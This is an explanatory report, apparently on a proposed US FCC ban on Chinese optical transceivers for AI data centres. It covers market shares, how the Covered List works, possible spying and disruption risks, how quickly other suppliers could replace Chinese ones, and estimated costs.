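A transceiver is about the size of a thick stick of chewing gum and plugs into a slot in a server or a network switch. One or more lasers produce light, and a modulator varies the light to carry the data. A detector turns incoming light back into electrical signals, and a signal-processing chip cleans up those signals. An 800-gigabit module usually combines eight channels of 100 gigabits a second each. The later 1.6-terabit modules use eight channels of 200 gigabits a second.

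Every optical cable needs a module at each end, so the number of modules grows quickly. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 AI processors, each with one connection to the main network. No switch has enough ports for all of them, so builders arrange switches in layers. With three layers, each stage of the network needs 100,000 connections for any processor to reach any other at full speed. A module in a switch can often serve two connections.

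| Stage of the network | Modules at the near end | Modules at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Processors to first layer of switches | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| First layer to second layer | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Second layer to third layer | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 150,000 |

That makes 350,000 modules, or 3.5 for each processor. Copper cables on the shortest runs would lower the number, and separate networks for storage and outside traffic would raise it. Some data centres need millions of transceivers, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). At 3.5 modules per processor, two million would serve about 570,000 processors.

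### Who makes them, and where

Estimates of China's share of the optical transceiver market vary with what analysts count. Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of all transceivers in 2025 and earned about 60 percent of the revenue from data communications transceivers, according to Counterpoint figures cited in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026). Martindale (2026) puts the Chinese share at 56 percent in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*.

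Innolight has about 27 percent of the market for data-centre transceivers, according to Electronics360. Eoptolink's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about two-thirds of Innolight's. Both companies sell little except transceivers, so Eoptolink's share was probably around 18 percent.

The American suppliers do much of their assembly in Asia too, some of it in China. These are the main places where five companies assemble transceivers:

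| Company | Headquarters | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Innolight | China | China, Thailand |
| Eoptolink | China | China, Thailand |
| Coherent | United States | Malaysia, China |
| Lumentum | United States | Thailand, China |
| Applied Optoelectronics | United States | Texas, Taiwan, China |

Chinese manufacturers depend on foreign companies for the parts that are hardest to make. Most of the signal-processing chips come from two American designers, Marvell and Broadcom, which have TSMC make them. The fastest lasers come mainly from Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom in the United States, and from Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric in Japan. Kwon notes that China's self-sufficiency in some advanced optical parts is low and that these parts could run short. Chinese companies are strongest at assembling and testing modules in huge numbers, and at releasing modules on time for each new speed.

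The Chinese modules that Innolight sells to American data centres often contain American chips and lasers. The US government could hurt Innolight more by restricting those parts than by barring the finished modules, but it would hurt the American customers just as much.

### How the Covered List works

In 2019 the FCC barred telecoms companies from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from suppliers it considered untrustworthy. A law passed the following year required it to publish a list of such equipment, known as the Covered List. The first version, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. At first the list only limited how subsidies could be spent. In 2022 the FCC finished the rules for refusing authorisation to new equipment on the list, according to Guancha's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), and the list became a way to keep products out of the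 country.

The process now works like this:

1. Congress, the Commerce Department, another national security agency or a group of agencies convened by the White House determines that some equipment poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC can't make this determination itself.
2. The FCC adds the equipment to the list without re-examining the evidence.
3. Nobody can obtain FCC authorisation for a new model of that equipment. Anyone who applies for authorisation has to certify that the product is not on the list.
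4. Models that already have authorisation stay on sale, but a new version normally needs a new authorisation.
5. For the product categories added since late 2025, a manufacturer can ask the Pentagon, or in most cases the Department of Homeland Security, for a "conditional approval" that exempts its product.

The second step usually takes one business day. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) gives this speed as one reason the administration prefers the FCC to the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers. Another is that the listings are hard to challenge. An FCC bureau makes them, and the FCC has argued that a company must appeal to the full commission before going to court.

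The law also requires that listed equipment be able to redirect or reveal users' data, allow someone to disrupt a network remotely, or "otherwise" pose an unacceptable risk. The last criterion is so broad that the requirement probably excludes very little.

The fourth step gives buyers less security than it seems to, because in October 2025 the FCC adopted a procedure for stopping imports of models it had already authorised. It used this procedure in June 2026 against equipment listed before 2025, and then proposed using it on some drones, as Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026) describes. People who already own such equipment can keep using it.

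Conditional approval is partly a way to bring factories to the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, an applicant must name every owner with a stake of at least 5 percent, list all components and their origins, and justify making the product abroad. It must also submit a plan for American production, with dates and committed spending, and report on progress every quarter. Goel and colleagues point out that approvals expire and renewal isn't guaranteed. Most successful applicants so far have come from the United States or allied countries.

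### From named companies to whole categories

Until December 2025, the FCC's Covered List contained products and services from 12 named organisations, all linked to China or Russia, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The FCC then began listing whole types of product based on where they are made.

| Date | What the FCC added | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | None to the companies named |
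| 2022–2024 | Kaspersky software and services from several Chinese telecoms carriers | None to the companies named |
| December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and critical drone parts | Exemptions from January 2026; toy drones removed in June |
| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers | Conditional approvals for some models |
| July 2026 | Foreign-made power inverters | Narrower definition in August |
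| July 2026 | Foreign-made advanced robots | None by late August |

These categories are not limited to China. The July notice from the FCC (2026) covers inverters made abroad "regardless of the nationality of the producer", so a German company's German-made inverter needs conditional approval too. The reasons also go beyond spying, as the agencies that made the July determinations cited cyberattacks and reliance on foreign supply chains.

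A product is "foreign-produced" unless it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65 percent of the total cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent for products delivered from 2029. For example, an inverter built in Ohio from $100 worth of parts, $70 of them American, is domestic if delivered before 2029 and foreign-produced if delivered later.

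The inverter listing was too broad at first. An inverter turns direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses, but many devices unrelated to the grid also make this conversion. On 20 August, about three weeks after the listing, the FCC (2026) adopted a narrower definition from the Pentagon. The listing now covers only inverters that can feed power to the grid alongside a utility and that have, or can accept, a connection for remote communication or control. Inverters that qualify for a particular US manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign-produced.

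This helped data centres, which use a lot of power-conversion equipment. Ordinary rectifiers and backup power supplies are less likely to fall under the new definition, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The drone listing was also narrowed by exemptions within about two weeks. So far the FCC has tended to list products first and clarify what the listing covers afterwards, but importers can't count on it to narrow a listing.

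### The rule on components from listed companies

On 22 July 2026 the FCC's three commissioners voted unanimously (FCC, 2026) to refuse authorisation to a device with a "logic-bearing" component from a company on the Covered List if the FCC would have refused a device made by that company. Previously, a listed company could be barred from selling its own device but still sell chips to another manufacturer. The rule took effect on 13 October, according to Pillsbury.

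The FCC said that "logic-bearing" components include everything except "dumb" ones such as screws and nails. But the rule applies only to suppliers named on the Covered List, and Innolight and Eoptolink aren't on it. Neither are CXMT and YMTC, so the rule doesn't affect their memory.

News reports in September caused some confusion by saying that Chinese transceivers had escaped the FCC's restrictions. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee, 2026) described the component rule. The FCC was still working on a separate plan to bar new Chinese transceivers.

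### The plan to bar new Chinese transceivers

Reuters reported on 4 August that the FCC was drafting the ban and hoped to publish and apply it before the end of the year, according to a summary by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The ban would cover new models, and its stated purpose was to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, planting malware or disrupting service in American data centres.

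Innolight's shares fell the day after the report, by as much as 14 percent according to some news outlets and 16 percent according to others (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*). Li (2026), in *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*, puts the loss in the suppliers' market value at $19.1 billion. Innolight pointed out that the FCC had not issued any document, Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, and TFC said it was assessing the possible effects, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

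American buyers objected quickly. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology lobby, wrote to the FCC on 13 August asking it not to list transceivers. Within weeks of the Reuters report, Microsoft and a few other companies met officials from the National Security Council and the White House science office. Microsoft had 35 American data centres under construction and 134 more planned.

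By November the plan had become weaker, or at least slower. AsiaOne reported that officials were considering a ban only on modules that carry 3.2 terabits a second. Morgan Stanley expects manufacturers to increase production of these modules in 2028 and data centres to install them widely in 2029. The FCC had still not commented publicly, and its August Covered List has no entry for transceivers.

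Some members of Congress want to move faster. In September a bipartisan group introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026). Like Section 5949, it would limit what federal agencies buy. The House Select Committee on China has urged the FCC to go ahead with a wider ban and objects in particular to Innolight, which the Pentagon added to the 1260H list in June.

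The FCC would also have to decide what makes a transceiver Chinese. It could copy the definition it used for inverters, go by the country of assembly or go by the company. The choice would have very different effects:

| Module | Banned if "foreign-produced"? | Banned if assembled in China? | Banned if the maker is Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight module from China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Innolight module from Thailand | Yes | No | Yes |
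| Coherent module from Malaysia | Yes | No | No |
| Lumentum module from China | Yes | Yes | No |
| American module assembled in Texas, mostly from Asian parts | Yes | No | No |

The "foreign-produced" definition would seriously harm American data centres, because almost no transceiver would escape a ban that used it. A module assembled in Texas would probably contain a signal processor from Taiwan and might contain lasers from Japan. A ban based on country of assembly would be easier on buyers, but Innolight could respond by moving more work to Thailand. Banning specific companies would best fit the spying argument, which is about who controls the manufacturer.

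### Do transceivers need FCC authorisation?

The plan assumes that optical transceivers need FCC authorisation, which the agency could refuse. The requirement normally covers products with digital circuits, as Goel and colleagues note, and transceivers contain very fast ones.

But the rules exempt some subassemblies, such as parts that sit entirely inside the case of a larger digital device, unless a company sells them as part of a complete system. A transceiver sits mostly inside a switch, but one end sticks out for the cable, so it is arguable whether the exemption applies. Manufacturers commonly test their transceivers against the FCC's emission limits and declare that they comply, which suggests that they don't rely on the exemption.

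For many devices that aren't radio transmitters, a supplier can test the product, keep the records and declare that it complies, without applying to anyone. The FCC can forbid this for a listed product, but it receives no application to reject and may not know the product exists.

The FCC has proposed to solve both difficulties by requiring full certification for every device in a category on the Covered List, even if the device would otherwise be exempt or could use a supplier's declaration. Replies to public comments were due by 21 September, and the FCC does not seem to have made a final decision. If it adopts the proposal and lists transceivers, it won't matter much whether they needed authorisation before.

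### Could a transceiver spy on a data centre?

A transceiver is a much better place to spy from than a DRAM chip because it runs its own software and all the data on a link passes through it. Traffic between data centres is usually encrypted, but operators often leave traffic inside an AI cluster unencrypted because encryption can slow it down. A transceiver could therefore read parts of a customer's data or of the model the cluster is training.

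The hard part of stealing data through a transceiver is getting it out, because the module has no separate connection to the internet. It can send data only into the switch or along the cable, and the other end of the cable is usually in the same building. The module would have to pick out useful data, put it in a properly addressed message, insert that message into the normal traffic and get it past the operator's security systems. An 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes a second, so the module could store only a tiny fraction of the data passing through it.

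The signal processor in an ordinary optical module corrects errors in a stream of bits but doesn't read messages or addresses. Marvell or Broadcom usually designs this chip, so a Chinese manufacturer that wanted the module to read traffic would have to tamper with an American company's product or hide another chip in a package that is already crowded and hot.

In the early 2010s the American company JDSU sold a module for gigabit links that could copy selected messages and send them across the network to a monitoring system. Customers wanted this feature, but a spy could also use it. Doing the same at 800 times the speed, without using noticeably more power, would be far harder.

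A malicious module could try to plant malware through the slow control connection that a switch uses to read information such as the module's temperature and serial number. If the switch's software has a bug, the module could send data designed to exploit it and then try to take over the switch. Operators can reduce this risk by updating the switch software and treating all data from modules as untrusted.

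Disruption is the most realistic of the three dangers. The software in a module can turn off its lasers, and a manufacturer could program it to do so after a set number of hours or when it receives a particular signal. If one supplier's modules all failed in the same week, a large cluster would stop, and its owner would struggle to find hundreds of thousands of replacements. The attack would work only once and would destroy the supplier's business. The Chinese government might accept that in a war over Taiwan, but it has no obvious reason to otherwise.

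The government has not published evidence that any Chinese transceiver has done any of this. Security consultants disagree about how serious the risk is, according to *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026).

The ban is also poorly suited to an urgent threat. Data centres would keep running the Chinese modules they have and could keep buying approved models. If the threshold were 3.2 terabits, they could install new Chinese modules below that speed for years. If officials believed these modules were stealing data now, they would presumably want them removed. The plan makes more sense as a way to gradually reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, with the security risk as an additional reason.

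### How quickly could other makers replace them?

Coherent, Lumentum and Broadcom are the American companies most likely to gain from a ban, according to Electronics360, which also reports that Coherent has signed a letter of intent for CHIPS Act money. Liu (2026), in *US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers*, expects opportunities for other non-Chinese suppliers. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, found in a report that Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace the Chinese companies.

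As a rough example, suppose the world makes 100 transceivers, Chinese companies make 67 of them, and American data centres buy 60. Even if all the other companies sold their 33 to American data centres, the data centres would be 27 short. Those companies would have to increase their output by about 80 percent to fill the gap.

The other companies would also have to catch up with demand that keeps growing. If American demand grows by 30 percent a year and they increase output by 60 percent a year, they need almost three years to catch up, and they never will if both grow at the same rate. These growth rates are assumptions, but they show why a threshold that takes effect in 2028 or 2029 would be much easier on buyers than a ban in 2026.

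If Innolight sold fewer modules to Americans, it would need fewer lasers and signal processors, and Lumentum or Marvell could sell those to its competitors. But the competitors would still need assembly lines, test equipment and trained staff. Cloud companies also test a new module for months before using it in a large cluster, since a single bad link can interrupt a training run.

A ban limited to new models would reduce Chinese supply gradually. Buyers could keep ordering and stockpiling approved 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules, and the loss would grow as those models became outdated. The risk to supply is greater if a supplier has to change a model, for example because a laser runs short, and the changed version needs a new authorisation that it can't get.

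New switch designs may also reduce dependence on Chinese transceivers. Nvidia and Broadcom are selling switches with co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts beside the switch chip and replace many of the plug-in transceivers. By 2029 data centres may need fewer transceivers per processor than they do now. Chinese companies are also trying to supply parts for the new design, so the change might not end that dependence.

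### What a ban might cost

Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of what a transceiver ban would cost. The best-known figure in the wider dispute, about $4.4 billion over five years, comes from the research arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby. CCIA's blog, Project DISCO, applies it to the FCC's recent restrictions based on place of manufacture, which don't include transceivers. In comments to the FCC, CCIA (2026) argued for a more targeted approach. It had made a similar request in May with seven other trade groups, in the *Multi Association Letter to Chairman Carr on Covered List Expansion* (2026).

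Critics of a ban on Chinese transceivers worry more about delay than about price. John Miller of ITI told Reuters that a ban could arguably bring data centre construction to a halt, because companies have already bought AI chips that would sit unused without modules to connect them. Neil Shah of Counterpoint also expects AI processors to spend more time idle, and costs to rise for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

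The prices involved show why delay matters so much. Suppose a transceiver costs $1,000, an AI processor costs $40,000 and the processor is useful for five years. For the cluster of 100,000 processors described above:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| All 350,000 transceivers | $350 million |
| All 100,000 processors | $4 billion |
| A 25 percent increase in transceiver prices | $87.5 million |
| Three months with all the processors idle | $200 million |

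A 25 percent increase in transceiver prices would add about 2 percent to the combined cost of processors and transceivers, which a large cloud company could easily absorb. A three-month delay would cost more than twice as much as the price increase, not counting lost customers. But Miller's warning applies mainly to a sudden and complete ban. If approved models stay on sale, few processors should sit idle for lack of modules in the first year. A ban with a 3.2-terabit threshold would affect almost nothing companies are building today.

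Carr, the FCC's chairman, does not appear to have defended the transceiver plan in public. The FCC defended the component rule by arguing that listed companies should not be able to get banned technology into the country inside someone else's product. Carr could defend the transceiver plan on legal grounds, since the FCC has to list equipment once a qualifying agency determines it is dangerous. He could also argue that American companies won't build more factories until they know that cheaper Chinese modules won't take their customers. A threshold with a fixed date would give them that assurance, and give Microsoft and Amazon time to approve other suppliers, provided the FCC announces it well before 2028.
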